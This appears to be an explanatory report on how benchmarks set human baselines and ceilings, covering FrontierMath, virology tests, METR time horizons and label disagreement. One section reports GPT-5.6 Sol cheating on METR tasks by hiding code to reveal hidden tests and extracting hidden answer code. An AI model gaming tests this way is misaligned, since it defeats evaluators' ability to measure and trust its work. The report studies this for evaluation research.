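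### When a model's answer shows that a problem is solvable

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, typically by spending several weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. At launch, the best model scored about 5%. Across all runs, models had solved three of the 50 problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified.

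In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 at its best reasoning setting. That is 40 of 41 problems, because Epoch AI normally leaves out the two of the 43 that are public. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and henry lists it at 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

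Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The share of problems solved by at least one model is now 100%, although this figure combines successes by different models at different times.

These solutions are evidence about the benchmark as well as the models. Each problem's author had already solved it, but the corrections showed that authors' answers are sometimes wrong. If a model that hasn't seen the key works from the problem statement alone and reaches the same six-digit number as the author, luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a random guess would match about once in a million attempts. The match therefore shows that the statement contains enough information to find the answer and that the key is correct. The second engineers on SWE-Bench Pro provided the same kind of check.

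This reasoning fails if the model has seen the answer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Before the correction, this included 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% and 50%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but the results give no sign that access raised the scores.

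A matching answer also doesn't prove that the model's reasoning was sound. The mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. GPT-5.4 solved one problem by using a preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about. A problem solved through a shortcut or an overlooked preprint is still solvable, but it may require less original mathematics than its author intended.

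A failure is much weaker evidence, because a correct answer can be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two such cases from January 2026. In one, faulty grading software had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved the problem after Epoch AI corrected the statement.

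Astra's 97.6% can be compared with a ceiling of about 100%, but not with the scores from the MIT contest, which took place before Tier 4 existed and used easier problems.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present a newer benchmark of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) and the other four models solved none. Nobody can be sure that 100% is attainable until people or models have settled all 68.

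### Virologists and the limits of expert review

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers a much narrower subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes it as a set of 279 questions that virology experts wrote and reviewed. AI developers use such tests to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology.

Virologists also specialize, so evaluators again have to choose between testing everyone on everything and matching people to questions. If they match each virologist with questions from their own area, the average score measures how well specialists do within their specialties. One person might not be able to reach that score on all 279 questions. A model that exceeds it has done better across the whole test than specialists do in their own areas, which is a stronger result than beating virologists who answered questions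 from every area.

Outscoring experts does not show that a model is close to the ceiling. If matched experts average 25% and a perfect answerer would score 95%, a model that scores 45% has nearly twice the experts' score but is still 50 points below the ceiling. A low expert average could also mean that the experts had too little time, that the questions depend on experience few of them share, or that the answer key is wrong. Evaluators can separate these explanations by asking the experts to justify their answers and having other specialists compare the justifications with the key.

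Expert review makes errors in the answer key less likely, but FrontierMath had expert review too. Model answers that match the key are also weaker evidence that the key is right when a question lists options, because guesses often match even a wrong key.

Because 172 of the questions require an image, a text-only model can attempt at most the other 107, or 38% of the test. Its score is comparable with an expert average only if that average covers the same 107 questions.

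### What STREAM asks developers to report

When an AI company publishes a score on a test like this, readers need to know who the experts were and how they took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what to disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in model reports, the documents that companies publish alongside new models. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They note that some model reports claim results "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were, and that others give no human comparison.

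Of the standard's 28 criteria, five concern baselines. If a developer used a human baseline, the model report should describe

- who the participants were and how the evaluator recruited them,
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's,
- how the evaluator got them to perform, which in practice means their time, pay and permitted resources.

If there was no human baseline, the developer should explain why one would have been inappropriate or infeasible, and should offer and explain another comparison. For the Erdős problems, for example, the developer would explain that no person has solved them, and could compare the model with other models.

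A grader gives one point for each criterion that a model report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit if the experts are described only in the benchmark's original paper. Under the standard, developers should also report how many questions the model answered and, if they used only part of a test, how they chose the questions. This would reveal that a text-only model had skipped 172 virology questions.

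A human baseline can also serve as a threshold for safety decisions. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a laboratory test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer states in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence for it, since answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. Before trusting such a threshold, a reader would want to know how many students took the test, how much time they had and how well they were paid.

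The standard measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a badly designed baseline can earn full marks if the company describes it completely. Epoch AI's account of the MIT contest is about mathematics, but it covers nearly everything on the standard's list, which is why the contest's weaknesses are easy to see.

### A scale from the average person to the top performer

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put human scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. It used a statistical framework by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The framework uses published scores to estimate one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark, so that two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

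| Group | Estimated capability | Benchmarks behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond (two scores), MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench, MATH |

On this scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the domain experts both score 2.54. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81. The lab concludes that leading models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It extends the trend in a straight line to forecast that leading models will reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

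The five human levels rest on only 14 scores, and several of those are not what the labels suggest. The MMLU paper estimated the domain experts' score of 89.8% rather than measuring it. Their other two scores come from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on which two groups of experts averaged 81.2% and 69.7%. One of the generalists' scores comes from a single computer science student. The top performers are the best player on GeoBench and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. The medallist scored 90% on MATH problems of every difficulty, but the lab uses that score for the hardest level.

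The "committee of domain experts" baseline is especially misleading. Its FrontierMath score of 35% comes from eight separate teams at MIT, which included many undergraduates. The score counts every problem that at least one team solved, so no single committee achieved it. The baseline's other score, 79.6%, measures how often finance experts agreed with each other rather than their accuracy.

The committee scored 1.56 points below the top performers. A panel's union score can't be lower than its best member's score, so this is possible only because the two groups consist of different people who took different tests.

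The forecast depends on the top performers' level, which is based on two scores. Models took roughly a year to climb the one point from skilled generalist to domain expert. At that pace, an error of half a point in the top performers' level would move the date by about six months, enough to put it outside the forecast's interval. The lab advises caution because human data are sparse.

More data would help, but people and models also find different things hard. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about everyday life, but this has often not been true of models. The framework's difficulty estimates depend mainly on how models perform, so people get a high capability estimate for answering common-sense questions that models fail. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average person ranked above both the generalists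 and the experts. The lab removed eight benchmarks to restore the expected order, and limits its conclusions to technical and scientific skills.

A reader objected that average people and experts are still employable, so models can't have overtaken them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that its scale measures accuracy on well-defined benchmark tasks and does not show that a model could replace an expert at work. Even for benchmark tasks, the scale gives a rough ordering at best. Comparing a model directly with the people who took a particular benchmark is more informative about that benchmark.

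The models on the scale are also out of date. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. These scores can't be compared with the lab's human levels because the index uses different units.

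## METR's time horizon: tasks measured by how long experts take

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale bases a benchmark's difficulty mainly on how models perform on it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It then finds a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length refers to the person's working time, and the model may need only minutes.

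Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because models were quickly reaching the top of individual benchmarks. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, so one scale can cover very different models. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

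The 170 tasks came from three collections. SWAA has the 66 shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from four file names, and each takes a person up to 30 seconds. HCAST has 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. Repairing a simulation's input files, for example, takes nine minutes. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, all rated at eight hours.

### From success rates to a length of time

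A model usually attempts each task eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of about 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). If β is below 0.25 for most models on a benchmark, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

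Suppose a model attempts five tasks with these results:

| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 62.5% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 37.5% | 37% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 25% | 25% |

The best-fitting curve has β = 0.54 and crosses 50% at two hours, which is the model's horizon. It crosses 80% at about 20 minutes, so the model reaches an 80% success rate only on much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

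If every human time in the table were twice as long, the horizon would be four hours, even though the model's results would be the same. The horizon therefore depends on how METR gets the human times.

### Who METR timed, and how

For HCAST, METR used contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the models and could not use AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

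The other two collections had different rules. For SWAA, METR timed its own employees with a web app, because its usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every run. Three or four people did each task. For RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools.

Each task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who took 2 and 8 hours, that is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts model performance better than the ordinary mean, which a single slow run can raise greatly. Twenty-one HCAST tasks had no usable times, so researchers estimated the times from similar tasks and from trial runs under looser conditions.

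In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Kwa and colleagues accept that the samples are small and the times noisy. They add that the people sampled were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the time ratings shorter, but knew less about each project than an employee would, which makes them longer.

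The second effect can be large. METR gave contractors real problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The models never completed the task that was easiest for maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half.

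A "two-hour task" on METR's scale is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. If the people who knew the code best were ten times as fast, the model in the example would have a horizon of 12 minutes when measured by their completion times.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a collection that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also leaves the growth rate unchanged. With a doubling time of seven months, overstating all horizons tenfold would put a forecast off by about two years. An error that differs between short and long tasks is more serious because it changes the growth rate.

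There is evidence that the relationship between human time and task difficulty varies along the scale. METR staff watched recordings of 50 runs and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time spent on instructions may partly explain this.

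Marcus goes further in *The latest AI scaling graph* and calls human time a flawed measure of difficulty, though he praises the care that went into the tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues more mildly that human time can't explain all differences in what models can do, because some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for models, and some jobs that would take a person extremely long are quick for a model. It still treats the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. The shallow curves in METR's data fit both views, because they show that human time predicts a model's success only loosely.

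### The people who failed

Every task was completed by at least one person, so all of them are possible, but many attempts failed. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 human runs on HCAST and RE-Bench (51%). Their appendix gives about 460 attempts for HCAST, which would make the success rate 62%. The success rate on the longer tasks was often below 50%. People succeeded in 236 of 249 runs on the very short SWAA tasks, partly because METR had dropped any task that more than one person failed.

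The ratings exclude people's failed attempts, much as ARC-AGI-3's action counts come only from people who completed a level. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that took successful people two hours. The people who attempted those tasks may have failed half of them too, so the model is not necessarily half as reliable as a person.

For example, suppose four people try a task. Two succeed, after 2 and 8 hours, and the other two stop after 8 hours without a solution. METR's rule gives a rating of 4 hours. But the two who failed would have needed more than 8 hours, if they could have done the task at all. Even if we treat them as finishing at exactly 8 hours, the geometric mean of all four times is (2 × 8 × 8 × 8)^(1/4), or 5.7 hours. If every rating rose by the same factor, the model's horizon in the earlier example would go from 2 hours to 2.8.

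Leaving out failures therefore makes models look worse on the time scale. Kwa and colleagues expect that the ratings of longer tasks are too short, that METR underestimates model performance as a result, and that it may also be underestimating the pace of improvement.

A failed run is useful for this correction only if the person made a serious attempt. If someone gave up after 20 minutes, we know only that the task would take them longer than that. Counting those 20 minutes as a completion time would shorten the rating. If both failures in the example were like this, the rating would fall to 1.2 hours.

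Kwa and colleagues also counted the failures another way, by calculating a time horizon for the people with the same curve that METR uses for models. The result was about 1.5 hours. They had expected about 8 hours, because they paid people for up to 8 hours per task. With a time horizon of 110 minutes, o3 had already passed METR's contractors on this measure in 2025.

METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low and not directly comparable with a model's horizon. Some people lacked the expertise for the task they got, and others stopped for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

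How much this excuses the failures depends on how many of them happened for this reason. Suppose people succeed in 50 of 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, and in 30 of the 50 failures they quit for better-paid work.

| How human failures count | People's success rate | A model that succeeds half the time is |
|---|---|---|
| Only successful runs count | 100% | Far behind |
| All failures count | 50% | Level |
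| Only the 20 serious failures count | 71% | Behind |

Kwa and colleagues say only that "a substantial fraction" of the failures were irrelevant to models, so the real figure could be between those in the last two rows. To narrow that range, METR could pay people a flat rate to keep working on each task and record why they stopped.

The problem is smaller on RE-Bench, where a run succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task. Some of those people must have scored below that average. If the human scores are spread about evenly around the average, a model that reaches it half the time is roughly level with a typical expert.

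### Few measured times for long tasks

As models improved, their time horizons moved into the range of task lengths with the least human data. In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. In the earlier collection, it had measured human times for 6 of the 14.

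A small check in the 2025 paper suggests how far off estimates can be. Annotators had judged how long problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors timed by METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems rated at under 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on each of two problems rated at one to four hours. The estimates were worst for the easy problems, where knowing the code saves the most time, so METR's estimates for long tasks may be better than the easy problems suggest. Two longer problems are too few to establish this, and neither took close to eight hours.

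Errors in the time ratings of the longest tasks have little effect on a weak model's estimated horizon. If the 4-hour and 8-hour tasks in the example really took 8 and 16 hours, the two-hour horizon would rise only to 2.6 hours, because the curve also depends on the shorter tasks. For a model whose horizon falls among the long tasks, the error in the horizon is nearly as large as the error in the ratings.

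Even if the human times were exact, a strong model would be hard to measure because it fails so few tasks. Suppose a better model solves the three shortest tasks in all eight runs, the 4-hour task in seven and the 8-hour task in six. The fitted horizon is about 12 hours, longer than any task the model attempted. One more success on the 8-hour task would raise it to about 22 hours.

METR's published intervals show the same problem. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier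 AI Models*, the page where it publishes new estimates, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the larger collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes only a small part of these differences to its new testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

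### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness.

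An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. The second column of the table shows the horizon under each choice for the five-task example, assuming that two of the five failures on the 4-hour task and three of the six on the 8-hour task were cheating runs that got the expected output.

| How cheating runs count | Horizon in the example | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
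|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 2 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3.1 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | About 55 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Only 5 of the 40 runs in the example involve cheating, but counting them as successes multiplies the horizon by more than 25. With those runs counted, the model succeeds nearly as often on long tasks as on short ones, so the curve is almost flat and reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task.

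METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the horizon is meant to show which tasks a model will complete as instructed, but it can underestimate ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but for Sol it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about its horizon. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and makes the results depend partly on how well the task's designers protected the answers.

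The highest of Sol's values is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, replacing contractors with experienced maintainers would change the human times by a factor of 5 to 18, and counting failed human runs as unfinished changed the invented task's rating by a factor of only 1.4. For a model that cheats this often, the rule for scoring cheating can matter more than any of METR's choices about the human times. METR also treats people differently from models. It excludes human runs that broke the rules (by using forbidden AI tools, for example) rather than counting them as evidence that the task takes longer.

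METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different horizon under clearer instructions.

### After the time horizon

METR has since used other evidence too. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks, including a limited version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

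The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an alternative that uses money instead of time. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the model is cheaper. METR measured it for six models on the speedrun and got values between $0 and $3,300.

The measure gives partial credit instead of scoring a model as pass or fail. It still depends on human data, which METR estimated without timing anyone. It interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The estimate includes those hours, whereas the time horizon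 leaves out the hours of people who failed.

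## Questions on which people disagree

METR can check whether a program works without relying on anyone's opinion. Some benchmarks instead test judgments, such as which emotion a comment expresses or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and their answer keys often use a panel's majority answer. This is reasonable if the panel was nearly unanimous. If it was closely split, the majority label only shows which answer was more popular, and the people who gave the other answer haven't necessarily made a mistake. With an ordinary label error, by contrast, a better-informed person could show that the key is wrong.

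A diagnosis has a right answer because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a biopsy may show which. But when a benchmark's answer key comes from doctors who looked at the same X-ray as the model, a high score shows that the model agrees with those doctors.

### A split of six to four

Suppose ten annotators (people who label data) answer a set of yes-or-no questions and split six to four on every one. A predictor that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, and no predictor can do better without knowing which annotator was chosen. If the majority answer is treated as correct, the same predictor scores 100% and the average annotator scores 60%. A leaderboard would then show the predictor 40 points above the human baseline, even though it only repeats what most of the annotators said.

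Another panel could produce a different answer key. If the wider population splits 60–40 on every item, a new panel of ten people would favour the population's majority answer 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and favour the minority answer 17% of the time. With ties broken at random, a predictor that always gives the population's majority answer would score 73% against the new panel's key.

Agreement between annotators is another common reference point. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that it approximates the upper limit on the performance of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. However, a classifier can exceed this level by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% give another, such a classifier agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while two random people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

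The ceiling can be much higher if one person or team wrote all the labels, because a model can learn how they judge. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) covers programs that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found that specialists agree on 82% to 88% of recordings, but this range did not limit models on a dataset labelled by a single team.

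### Noise ceilings in a study of faces

A noise ceiling is the best agreement a predictor can reach with people who disagree among themselves. Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound for it. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how well six neural networks predict which faces people find similar.

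The 864 participants worked in groups of 12, and each group judged its own set of 72 pairs of computer-generated faces. A participant saw six pairs at a time and arranged them from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair. The network ranked the same six pairs, and its score was the average rank correlation with the participants. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The network's ranking is the same for everyone in a group, so it can't score 1 unless the whole group agrees.

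Averaging everyone's ranks and then ranking the averages gives the single ranking that correlates best with a group. For the upper noise ceiling, Guo and colleagues correlated this combined ranking with each participant's own ranking and averaged the results. For the lower one, they did the same but left each participant out of the combined ranking they compared with that participant's. An invented example with three people and three face pairs shows the difference.

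| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of pair 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Rank of pair 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank of pair 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Correlation with the ranking of all three people | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 (upper) |
| Correlation with the ranking of the other two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 (lower) |

The correlations for B and C fall from 0.5 to 0 when their own ranks no longer count. (Leaving out either of them creates a tie, and the zero is the average over the two ways of breaking it.)

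One person must be held out because each person's judgements, including any slips, pull the combined ranking towards them. A model can't predict those slips, so the upper noise ceiling is higher than even a perfect model would be expected to score with new participants. The lower noise ceiling is biased downwards because the remaining people give only a rough estimate of what the population thinks. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) describes both biases and says the true value should lie between the two estimates.

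The range narrows as the group grows. On yes-or-no questions that split the population 60–40, the true ceiling is 60%. The average range is 53% to 70% with five people and 55% to 64% with twelve.

In the face study, the six networks' scores did not differ significantly on randomly chosen faces seen from the front. Without a noise ceiling, readers could not have told whether the networks were all nearly perfect or all had room to improve. All six had room to improve, falling 0.14 to 0.20 short of the ceiling on a transformed correlation scale. When Guo and colleagues designed faces to make the networks disagree, the gap grew to between 0.25 and 0.50.

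The ceiling reflects only careful participants. Guo and colleagues excluded 253 of 1,117 people (23%) for failing a practice trial, ranking repeated faces inconsistently, or finishing in under eight minutes. Keeping these people would probably have lowered the ceiling and made the networks look closer to it.

### How much of the error on emotion labels is unavoidable?

The same reasoning can be reversed to ask how many of a model's errors no model could avoid. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examines this question for GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 short texts with labels for 27 emotions and "neutral". Each text has 3.4 annotators on average.

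Inoshita scores a prediction against the label of one randomly chosen annotator. The irreducible error, which no model could avoid, is then the Bayes error described earlier (100% minus the attainable ceiling), except that the randomness comes from the choice of annotator. If the population splits 60–40 on a text, even the best prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong.

The population's shares are unknown, and estimates from a few annotators per text are too low, as in the earlier example of toss-ups. For a text that splits 60–40, the estimate averages 24% with three annotators, 30% with five and 36% with twelve, instead of 40%. The estimate is 100% minus the upper noise ceiling, so it is too low by the same amount that the ceiling is too high.

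Statisticians have methods that correct for small samples, but some overcorrect. Inoshita tested three methods on artificial data with a known irreducible error of 26.1%.

| Method | 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares, uncorrected | 18.9% | 21.7% |
| Correction that learns typical patterns of disagreement from all the texts | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| NSB, a correction applied to each text separately | 32.5% | 30.1% |

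Going from three annotators to five narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from about 14 percentage points to 8. The middle method looks nearly perfect, but the artificial data had the kind of structure it assumes, so it may do worse on real labels.

For GoEmotions, Inoshita wanted a lower bound on the irreducible error that would hold whichever method was right. He first split each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the irreducible error and the other to score the classifier, which serves the same purpose as holding out a participant in the face study. He then tried to remove careless labels by assuming that each annotator sometimes labels at random. Finally, he applied the uncorrected method to the cleaned labels because that method gives the lowest estimate.

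With the emotions merged into seven categories, the classifier's error was 38.8%. The irreducible error was at least 15.0%, which is 39% of the classifier's error. With four categories, the irreducible share was at least 38%. The lowest such figure under any of the settings he tried was just under 34%, so he claims only that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

This 33% is a share of one classifier's errors, not an error rate. In the seven-category version, the classifier was right 61% of the time, and the bound implies that no model could be right more than 85% of the time. The share also depends on the classifier. GPT-4o-mini made more errors on the same texts, and 28.5% of them were irreducible.

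The irreducible share of the classifier's error is probably well above 33%. In a simulation with as few annotators per text as GoEmotions has, the cleaning step put the share of random labels at 38% when it was actually 21%, so it also removed real disagreement. With 15 annotators per text, the error fell to about 2 percentage points. The highest estimates put the irreducible error at 103% of the classifier's error, but Inoshita treats figures above 100% as a sign that something is wrong with the estimate. Perfect accuracy on these labels is therefore impossible, but they are not enough to determine whether this classifier has already reached the limit.

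### When experts disagree about an X-ray

Disagreement also makes it harder to tell good test-takers from bad ones. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, so a coin flip will always match one of them.

They propose comparing scores with an expected accuracy, which is the score a typical expert would get against the majority label. If a share *p* of experts agree with the majority on an item, another expert has a probability *p* of matching it. For a test with *n*ₖ items at each level of agreement *p*ₖ, and *N* items in total,

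expected accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σₖ *n*ₖ*p*ₖ

With 60 unanimous items and 40 on which experts split three to two, this is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.6)/100, or 84%.

Someone who flips a coin on every yes-or-no item scores 50% on average, however much the experts agree. A typical expert scores 40 points higher on items with 90% agreement, but only 10 points higher on items with 60% agreement, a lead that luck can easily hide on a short test. The expert's chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100 is 99% at 90% agreement and about 1 in 60,000 at 60% agreement.

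Elangovan and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labeled 500 X-rays, and three others had taken the test. The table shows how accurately the three radiologists and Google's Gemini 3 detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Expected accuracy | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
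| 5 of 5 | 345 | 100% | 98% | 72% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 92% | 93% | 72% |

The radiologists' lead shrinks from 26 points on the unanimous X-rays to 5 on the most disputed ones. They still have a clear lead in the overall score because most of the X-rays were unanimous.

The overall score was more misleading for enlarged hearts. Elangovan and colleagues compare F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. On all X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 0.66, but on the unanimous ones the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.35. The second gap looks larger than it is because only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so about 13 false alarms were enough to give Gemini a very low F1. Its accuracy was still 91%, compared with 98% for the radiologists.

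Expected accuracy describes a typical expert and is not a ceiling. Elangovan and colleagues write that accuracy on items with 60% agreement is likely to be 60% "regardless of humans or machines", but this is wrong for a machine that has learned which answer is more popular. If the population splits 60–40, such a machine would match the majority of a five-person panel 68% of the time, compared with 54% for a person outside the panel. The paper discusses 2022 simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models scored 67% and people 57%, and suggests that chance could explain the difference. A systematic advantage from giving the most common answer is at least as plausible.

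A second dataset covers about 201,000 mammograms from Germany's screening programme, each read by two doctors, with a third opinion when they disagreed. No doctor was held out for comparison with the labels, so Elangovan and colleagues drew the "human" answers from the labels themselves. This guaranteed a human score of 100% on the unanimous mammograms. The AI system's score of 58% on those mammograms is still informative, because its answers did not contribute to the labels.

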